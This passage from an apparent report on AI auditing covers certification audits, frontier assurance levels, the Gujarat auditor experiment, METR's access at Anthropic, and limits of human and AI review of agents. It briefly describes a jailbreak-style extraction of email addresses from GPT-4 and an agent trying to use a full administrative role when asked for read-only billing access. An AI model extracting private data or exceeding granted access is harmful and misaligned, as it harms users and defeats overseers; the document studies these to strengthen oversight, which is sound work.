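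One of the lender's controls is that a trained officer reviews refusals. An auditor would judge the design of this control by reading the procedure and the training material and asking an officer to demonstrate a review. The auditor would check that the officer sees the credit file as well as the score, has the authority to reverse the refusal, and completes the review before the letter goes out. The software should also block any letter that lacks an officer's approval. If the officer sees only the score, the design is poor even if the officer works diligently.

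To test operating effectiveness, the auditor would draw refusals from the whole year, because one successful demonstration does not show that the review worked on other days. The auditor would check each refusal for the reviewer's name, the time of the review, the documents the officer opened and the reason for the decision, then compare the reviewers' names with the training records. Suppose 57 of 60 refusals pass, but officers who had not finished their training signed the other three. If the auditor drew the 60 at random, the estimated failure rate for the year is 5%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

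But auditors often choose records by judgement, for instance by taking more from busy weeks or new staff, and then they cannot make such an estimate. The rules in NABCB's checklist require only "appropriate sampling", and the audit report must include a disclaimer that it is based on a sample.

Even perfect audit results would not show that the refusals were right. If 200 of the month's 400 wrong outputs were refusals and trained officers reviewed them all, the officers would reverse 88 and confirm 112 at the 44% catch rate from the experiment with teaching videos. Each of the 112 confirmed refusals would have a complete record, with a trained officer's name and a reason, so an auditor testing whether the review took place would count it as a success for the control.

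The lender could get more out of the audit by writing a more demanding control, such as "officers catch at least 80% of seeded errors each quarter". The auditor could then check whether the seeded errors were realistic, whether officers knew about them and whether the lender reported the results honestly. The lender could also set an objective for the system's error rate, such as keeping it below 5%. Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors have to determine whether an organisation has achieved the objectives of its own management system, so they would need to see evidence for that rate. Auditors can check results this way, but only those the lender chose to make an objective, and somebody still has to measure them.

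### Deeper audits for frontier developers

A week or two of interviews and record checks may be enough to audit a lender with one model. It is much less convincing for a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI. Such a company has many models, some of which only its own staff use, and a serious failure could harm people who have never dealt with the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that combine a process audit of the whole company with system tests.

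A major concern in process audits is the abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, a company's public chatbot may be well protected while an internal version has fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The auditor may test one configuration while customers use another. A thief may also copy the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

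They therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels do not rank companies by safety, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time | Main access | Rough cost | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
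| 2, moderate | At least several months | Some access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant decisions; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
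| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computing; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 they considered level 1 the peak of existing practice and expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and funders invested soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

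At level 1, the auditor mostly runs system tests on one system and relies on the company's statements for much of the rest. Brundage and colleagues concede that people in some other fields would not call this an audit. At level 2, the auditor goes further by repeating some of the company's own tests and checking whether the company followed its own rules when it released the model. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would normally look instead for evidence that the company had run the tests and acted on the results.

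The higher levels are for cases where the auditor cannot assume good faith. At level 3, someone other than the audited company has to fund the audit, and a certification lapses automatically when something important changes. Level 4 draws on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it could one day help the United States and China verify each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety. An ordinary business would not need this for a credit model. The table shows what an auditor has to obtain before ruling out deliberate deception, and an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor obtains far less.

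### Internal audit at frontier developers

At the lower levels, outside auditors come for a limited time and see what the company agrees to show them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that developers also set up internal audit departments, as banks and listed companies do. Such a department reports to the board instead of the managers whose work it examines, and in principle has unrestricted access to the company's information.

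A process audit could examine the model, the surrounding system or the company's governance. At the model level, auditors would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves, and whether its safety filters withstand attack. Model-level audits give the most direct evidence, but they require scarce specialists and can delay a release. Their findings also go out of date quickly as users discover new ways around the safeguards. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor who examined one release a year would miss most of them.

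At system level, auditors would examine who can access an unreleased model, whether the logs record misuse and how staff respond to incidents. Existing IT auditors could do much of this, and the controls change more slowly than the models. At governance level, auditors would check who can approve or stop a release and whether warnings reach the board. Gomez and colleagues rate this as the cheapest and most durable kind of audit. It also gives the least direct evidence about the model's behaviour, since a board can follow its procedure and still approve a dangerous release because of a bad test.

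They recommend covering all three levels if the company can afford it, because auditors at one level may notice a failure at another. Their ratings of cost and durability seem plausible, but they are judgements rather than measurements. They also favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, which limits how many outsiders see sensitive information. An all-internal team would be easier to keep secure but harder to keep independent.

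Internal audit would not replace the outside audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, because its findings would rarely reach the public. Its main advantage is that internal auditors are present all year and can examine a model while only the company's own staff are using it.

### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot and has a policy that it must not reveal personal data. An auditor can confirm that the policy exists, that staff know it and that someone investigates leaks. But somebody has to try to extract personal data from the chatbot to find out whether it keeps that data private.

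*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows how an auditor can measure such a risk. It uses published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model had email addresses in its context, and testers tried to make it disclose them. It disclosed none when simply asked. When the testers included one example of a model giving away such data, it disclosed addresses in 51% of trials, and with three examples it did so in 84%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Eticas, gave this result the worst grade on a scale from A to E.

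The auditors graded the model on its worst result because the 45% average would hide that the protection held only when nobody put pressure on it. The firm set its own thresholds for each grade, and they are still provisional. Another auditor might grade the model differently, but would be working from the same percentages, which the lender's policy document could not provide.

| Claim the lender might make | Can a process audit support it? | Evidence needed |
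|---|---|---|
| "Named people are responsible for our AI and can stop it." | Yes | Policies, interviews, records of past decisions |
| "Trained officers review our refusals before the letters go out." | Yes, within the limits of the sample | Review logs and training records |
| "When we find a fault, we investigate and correct it." | Yes, for the faults the lender found | Complaints followed through to the fix |
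| "Our system gets fewer than 5% of applications wrong." | Only with system tests | A random sample of outputs with reliable answers |
| "Our system treats men and women with similar risk alike." | Only with system tests | A comparison across many cases |
| "Our chatbot does not reveal personal data." | Only with system tests | Repeated attempts to extract the data |
| "We were right to refuse this applicant." | No | A review of the applicant's own file |
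| "We comply with the law." | No, as a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit | A separate legal assessment |
| "We have hidden nothing from the auditor." | No, at the depth of a certification audit | Access closer to assurance levels 3 and 4 |

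## How far process audits can be trusted

A process audit can in principle establish that trained officers review the lender's refusals, but a particular certificate shows this only if the audit was done well. The auditors may have examined the wrong system, or a version that the lender has since replaced. They may have read tidy records of cursory reviews. The lender also chose the auditors, pays them and controls much of what they see.

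### Who decides what the audit covers

Our lender might leave only its chatbot out of an audit. A New York City law on hiring software shows what can happen when organisations judge for themselves whether they need an audit at all.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The "bias audit" required by the law is a system test. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours candidates of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most favoured group. If a tool passed 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio would be 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could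 publish this figure and keep using the tool.

Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides human judgement. An employer whose managers also read the applications can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the law gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer even if the reviewer does little.

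For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no such software, or decided that the law did not cover them, and the paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because candidates rarely know that software has scored them. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the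 same companies.

Employers would have less room to exempt themselves if they all had to register the hiring software they use and explain any exemption they claim. The city could then check a random sample of the explanations. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could list the AI systems that the organisation uses but left out of the scope, so that customers would not have to ask.

### Certificates that outlive the system

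If our lender retrains its model every month, it will use about 11 new versions between annual visits from its certification body, and the auditors will not see any of them in use.

The findings of a process audit go out of date more slowly than those of a system test. A measured error rate applies only to one version of the model, whereas the finding that the lender tests each version before release can stay true for years. But processes also change. The head of credit risk may leave without anyone taking over the quarterly review, or the lender may replace its own model with one from a provider that does not share test results.

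The usual remedy is to let certain changes, as well as dates, end the certificate. The lender would have to tell the certification body when it changes providers, starts automating a new kind of decision or removes a human check, and the certificate would lapse unless the auditors reviewed the change. Brundage and colleagues require something similar at their higher assurance levels. The list of changes has to be short, because if every monthly retraining triggered a new audit, the lender would either stop improving its model or stop reporting the changes.

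### Audits that produce comfort

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting professor Michael Power, is the best-known account of how audits can become empty. It describes the spread of auditing through British hospitals, universities and public agencies. Checking the work of a surgeon or a teacher is expensive and takes expertise, so auditors check the organisation's own system for checking it. Managers respond by making that system easy to audit, with more forms, targets and sign-offs.

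Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. The records may stop reflecting the work, so that the auditor examines a paper version of the organisation while staff carry on as before. Or staff may shape their work around the records, doing whatever they can document. In both cases the audit still reassures ministers, customers and boards, an effect Power called "comfort". He described auditing as a ritual because people keep performing it without much evidence of what it achieves. When an audited organisation fails, the usual response is to demand more audits.

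Our lender's officers could easily do this. Suppose the auditors criticise them for leaving the "reason" box empty. The lender adds a drop-down menu, and at the next audit every file has a reason, usually "score consistent with file". The records have improved, but the officers spend no more time on each application. In a worse case, a French maker of breast implants passed audits of its quality system for years while using industrial silicone.

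Power's argument explains how audits can fail, but it is mostly interpretation and cannot establish how often they do. It also doesn't show that auditors should ignore records. Auditors can choose the cases themselves, arrive unannounced and talk to officers without a manager in the room. They can also ask for results that are harder to produce through paperwork alone, such as the share of seeded errors that officers caught.

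The American company Delve makes software that helps companies pass security audits. These include SOC 2, in which an accountant reports on a supplier's controls over its customers' data, and ISO 27001, the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. Many large customers will not buy software from a supplier that hasn't passed one of these audits. In March 2026, an anonymous writer, deepdelver, alleged in *Delve* that the company produced fake evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and sent clients to "certification mills" that approved the results. Other accounts of the allegations, such as Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, describe nearly identical reports for different clients and evidence of controls that never existed.

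Delve denies this. Infinity Compliance quotes Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, as calling the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", and according to Inc., the company attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain some of the shared text, because honest audit reports also have long passages in common about the criteria and the auditor's duties. They would not explain identical descriptions of what different auditors found at different companies.

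The claims remain allegations, but they have already harmed Delve, which investors had valued at $300 million. Clients have said they are moving to its rivals, and it has left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the reports are false, companies that relied on them may be liable. Corporate Compliance Insights adds that at least one listed company reportedly described itself as "SOC 2 Type II audited" in securities filings based on a Delve report.

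A customer who receives one report has little chance of noticing that a hundred other companies received the same one. An accreditation body could find out by comparing all the reports an auditor issued in a year, ignoring the standard passages. This would be cheap and would work as well for ISO/IEC 42001 as for security. It would catch copied reports, but not equally unfounded ones written separately for each client.

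### The experiment in Gujarat

Delve's clients wanted a favourable report quickly, and anyone selling audits had a reason to give them one. The same conflict of interest exists wherever organisations choose and pay their auditors. The strongest evidence on how much it matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported it to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited each audit team to 15 factories, barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years running, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors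 could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system. Under this system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random instead of letting it choose one. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

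Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at factories in the old system, where auditors were not expecting them. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings from the same outlets.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
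| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings in the same range when colleges measured | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading looks compliant without looking suspiciously low. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found that 59% did.

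The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the table shows that auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the same auditors reporting more truthfully when they had less to gain from a false report, rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

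Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audit visit. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest factories were the ones that cleaned up. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator punished severe violations far more often. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

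The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. It depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping their most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think these readings are genuine, because the same factories had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform's benefits were $7,300 per factory and its costs $1,300.

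Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say exactly how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution jumped in the new system when the bonus began. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If a factory can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with occasional re-checks. Higher pay without re-checks would just give a dishonest auditor more money. The experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for factories to find ways of corrupting the colleges.

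### What would carry over to AI

Our lender chooses and pays its certification body, as the Gujarat factories did with their auditors, and a body that refuses too many certificates may lose clients to a more lenient competitor. The rules in ISO/IEC 42006 against advising clients do not remove this incentive. Nobody has measured how much it distorts AI audits. The 29% from Gujarat can't be used as an estimate, because large certification bodies have reputations to protect, while Gujarat's auditors were competing mainly on price.

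Re-checks could work well for the parts of an AI audit that a second team can measure again. Suppose the lender's auditors examined 60 refusals and reported that trained officers had reviewed all of them. A second team could draw another 60 from the same year. If it found nine that no trained officer had reviewed, the first team would have to explain the difference. The re-checks need not be frequent. If an auditor falsified ten results and each had a 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance that none would be re-checked is only about 11%.

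In one respect, AI is easier to re-check than a factory. Nobody can measure last month's smoke, but the lender can run the same applications through last month's model again if it has kept a copy. Keeping one may be impossible if a provider hosts the model and withdraws it.

Other parts of a process audit have no equivalent of a pollution reading. Two competent auditors may disagree about whether the lender's impact assessment was thorough, and a re-check would not establish which of them was right, so paying auditors to be accurate would achieve little. The problem is worse for the most serious risks from frontier AI. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI is premature, because companies do not make standard claims about it and researchers have no settled way of measuring it.

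Gujarat also had a regulator that could shut a factory down, and a court had made the audits compulsory. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so if certification bodies began assigning auditors at random and publishing unflattering results, the lender could give up its certificate. A government would probably have to require the audits before it could take away the lender's choice of auditor.

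Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and a bank regulator could probably find as many to examine credit models. But very few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and a new team might spend months learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. A central fund and independent re-checks would still be possible with only a few auditors, and they seem the most realistic of the Gujarat reforms for frontier AI.

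### Do certified organisations do better?

Some studies have found that organisations certified to management standards do better than others, which suggests that the standards produce more than paperwork. None of these studies was about AI. Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School worked on two of the most relevant.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard. The adopters survived longer, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster than those of similar companies without the certificate. They were also more likely to report no workplace injuries that qualified for compensation, but their total injury costs did not clearly fall.

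*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, which set out how to manage health and safety much as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI. Workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification, but after certification their injuries and illnesses also fell by about a fifth relative to comparable workplaces.

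A simple comparison would have combined these two effects. Suppose certified workplaces have three injuries a year per 100 workers and others have five. Certification might have prevented two injuries, or the certified workplaces might already have had only three. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing the change in injuries at workplaces that certify with the change at similar workplaces that never do. Even this is not conclusive, because a company may seek certification in the same year it hires a better safety manager, who might have reduced injuries without it.

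This problem matters to a lawmaker considering compulsory certification, but not to a customer choosing between two suppliers. The customer wants the safer supplier, whether the certificate made it safer or only attracted a company that was already careful. But if certified companies are safer only because careful companies choose to certify, forcing careless ones to do so would add costs without preventing injuries.

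The result is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, but a similar study of AI would be hard. Many American employers have to record injuries whether or not they hold a certificate, so researchers could count the injuries. Nobody keeps such a record of wrong AI outputs. Regulators could make the study possible by requiring both certified and uncertified lenders to measure their error rates on random samples, using the same definition of an error.

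### What the auditor gets to see

Even an honest auditor with the right incentives depends on the organisation for information. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recently gave outsiders unusually deep access. This example shows what access can add to an audit and what the public may still not learn.

METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that they held about 15 interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists internal data on how Anthropic trains its models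 and how much computing power it uses, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future one, and the company's own estimates of the speed-up. METR was estimating the speed-up and judging the company's account of it, not auditing the company against a standard, but a process auditor needs much the same kind of access.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main published evidence is an index that combines many tests of ability. On that index, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted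 for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and said the material could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and kept the right to disclose that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

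These terms are much better than silence, but on the published evidence alone, the speed-up could still be slight or nearly threefold. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case. That may be right, but METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are uncertain about it. Readers who have not seen the evidence cannot weigh these statements against each other. Most people will never read the caveats. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simply states that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

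The access did let METR discover that Anthropic's public statement about the speed-up from AI, though defensible, was more confident than its private one. Readers would care about this difference but could not have found it in Anthropic's public documents. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but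 found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, then by the time outsiders could read the review, it had made about as much progress as it used to make in seven months.

Whether METR is independent enough for this work is disputed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably fail the stricter tests that apply to accountants. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some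 of those employees. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

METR (2026) published a review in May that found Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. This counts against the suggestion that METR only says what Anthropic wants to hear. The objection that METR might soften its reports to keep its access is harder to answer. An evaluator may keep its access after publishing one unwelcome finding, but it cannot be sure of keeping it after several, and readers cannot tell whether that uncertainty has made its reports milder. Two and a half people also cannot watch a whole company, however independent they are.

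A law could give evaluators a right of access that the company cannot revoke, and could let a regulator read the unredacted report in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a quicker route, having Congress subpoena the full report from Anthropic. Either way, someone outside Anthropic and METR could judge whether the redactions were necessary and whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. The public still could not check that evidence, though Anthropic may have a good reason for withholding it.

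## When AI produces more than people can review

METR had too few evaluators to watch all of Anthropic, and an organisation can also have too few people to review AI outputs one at a time. If our lender's officers spend six minutes on each file, 10,000 applications a month take 1,000 hours, or about seven full-time officers. If the lender grows to 100,000 applications a month, the AI can score the extra ones at little cost, but the lender will need nearly 70 officers to review them all.

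Review also limits how much time AI can save. If an underwriter takes 30 minutes to decide an application unaided and six minutes to review an AI's decision, even an instant AI cannot make the lender more than five times as fast. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experts took about 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it. An organisation that reviewed every output could therefore work at most 3.7 times as fast, however good the AI became, unless its staff reviewed faster.

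More time helps only if the reviewer can tell whether the output is right. A loan officer can find a double-counted car loan by opening the credit file, but could not tell whether 2,000 lines of new code for the credit model contain a flaw, even with a week to read them. Researchers who study how people can supervise AI that outperforms them call this problem "scalable oversight". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI's work to overwhelm people long before experts become unable to understand it. Lack of time also limits understanding, since an expert who could understand a piece of work in a day may have only ten minutes for it.

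### Code written by AI

Software developers already face this problem. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that each engineer contributes 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If reading a day's code used to take an hour, reading 45 times as much would take more than a working week.

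Engineers could in principle read all the code that AI produces. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that engineers keep "final approval", but also calls Claude the "primary creator and reviewer" of Anthropic's code. Final approval could mean reading a change closely or accepting a summary of it. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

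No leading developer publishes figures on how well its staff understand what AI agents write, so Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects, whose reviews are public. They compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. The typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate on changes with no trace of AI use and to 36% on changes with such traces. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces.

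These figures don't prove that reviewers became careless. If code tripled and comments per line halved, reviewers may have written more comments in total than before. They may also have had less to say because the code was cleaner. But a reviewer who has three times as much to read in the same hours must skim or leave some unread.

### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents also take actions, such as running commands, deleting files or sending messages, and a person may have to approve each action before it happens. Suppose our lender uses an agent to assemble loan files, and the agent takes 20 actions per application. If officers spent ten seconds approving each action, they would need about 560 hours a month, on top of the 1,000 hours for the loan decisions.

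Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate could be reasonable. To find out whether users would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run.

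Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits if it interrupts users less. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than a developer with a real database. Low stakes might explain a low catch rate overall, but they do not readily explain the decline, because the stakes were the same throughout the session. The automated check's result is harder to interpret because Anthropic did not report the check's false alarm rate in the same test.

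Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for most individual users and small teams. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge a run of doubtful actions after a long stretch with little to approve. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

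People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them about its plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Reviewing one plan instead of 50 commands would also save a lot of time. But some dangerous actions appear only when the agent carries out the plan. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. A person who had approved a plan to "set up billing access" would not have known that Claude would try to use that role.

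### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with use, because supervising an agent erodes the abilities that supervision requires. Users must judge each of the agent's steps while finishing their own work, and after many routine approvals they stop reading closely. The agent's record of its reasoning, tools and changing plans is too long and arrives too fast to follow, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

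Over months, reviewers also get less practice at the underlying task. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. Operators matter most when the machine fails, but the more the machine does, the less prepared they are to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever comes with a short, confident summary, training will reward such summaries, and users will find the next version's work even easier to approve without thinking.

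The paper reviews other people's research and reports no new data, and the evidence supports some of its claims better than others. Approval fatigue has the best support, including an experiment by Anthropic that appeared the same month. The evidence for lost skill is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite users' own accounts and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, a very different task from supervising an agent. Bodkin and colleagues cite more relevant experiments by Shen and Tamkin, who randomly assigned developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood it less well and were worse at finding faults, but they had failed to gain a new skill rather than lost one they already had. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

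Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people something to read, whereas an agent needs their permission to act, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. That seems right for approval requests, but organisations can also change the task, for instance by having software handle routine requests so that people see fewer of them.

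Mitchell and colleagues recommend some of this, including automated checks and grouping related actions into one review. They would also have people regularly work without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks, and would plant known errors to detect fading attention. Many of these measures would reduce fatigue or maintain skills but add to the hours the lender needs. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data.

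### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer does not tire and costs very little. In Litvak's test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, the best system caught 71, at about four cents each. The worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Most of the systems were general-purpose models that companies have since replaced, so newer ones may do better.

In one of the seven omissions that every system missed, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader would ask whether the researchers had left out inconvenient results.

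The 11 systems Litvak lists made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers. Many must be duplicates, and some may identify real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure false positives, so nobody knows how many are wrong. An editor who spent one minute on each comment would need about six hours per paper, so pooling AI reviewers can produce more comments than people have time to read.

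Adding more AI reviewers also helps less than one might expect, because they tend to miss the same errors. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a particular error would have been the product of their individual miss rates, or about 1 in 6,500. Together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors. Running the same model three times did not uncover any more errors.

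People and AI can also share blind spots. Readers can work out from Anthropic's totals how the 1,053 dangerous commands divide between the testers and the automated check.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the automated check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of six. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

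A second AI, like a second loan officer, adds most when it has different information from the first. If it reads only the same bank deposits, it will probably also misjudge the applicant who was on parental leave. Even a less capable model might avoid that mistake if it could also check with her employer.

AI reviewers can also miss errors because they do not check for them. In an October 2026 experiment, Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review one-page briefs drafted by another AI. Each brief contained nine figures from company accounts, and the reviewer could look up the correct values. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. By that measure, checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

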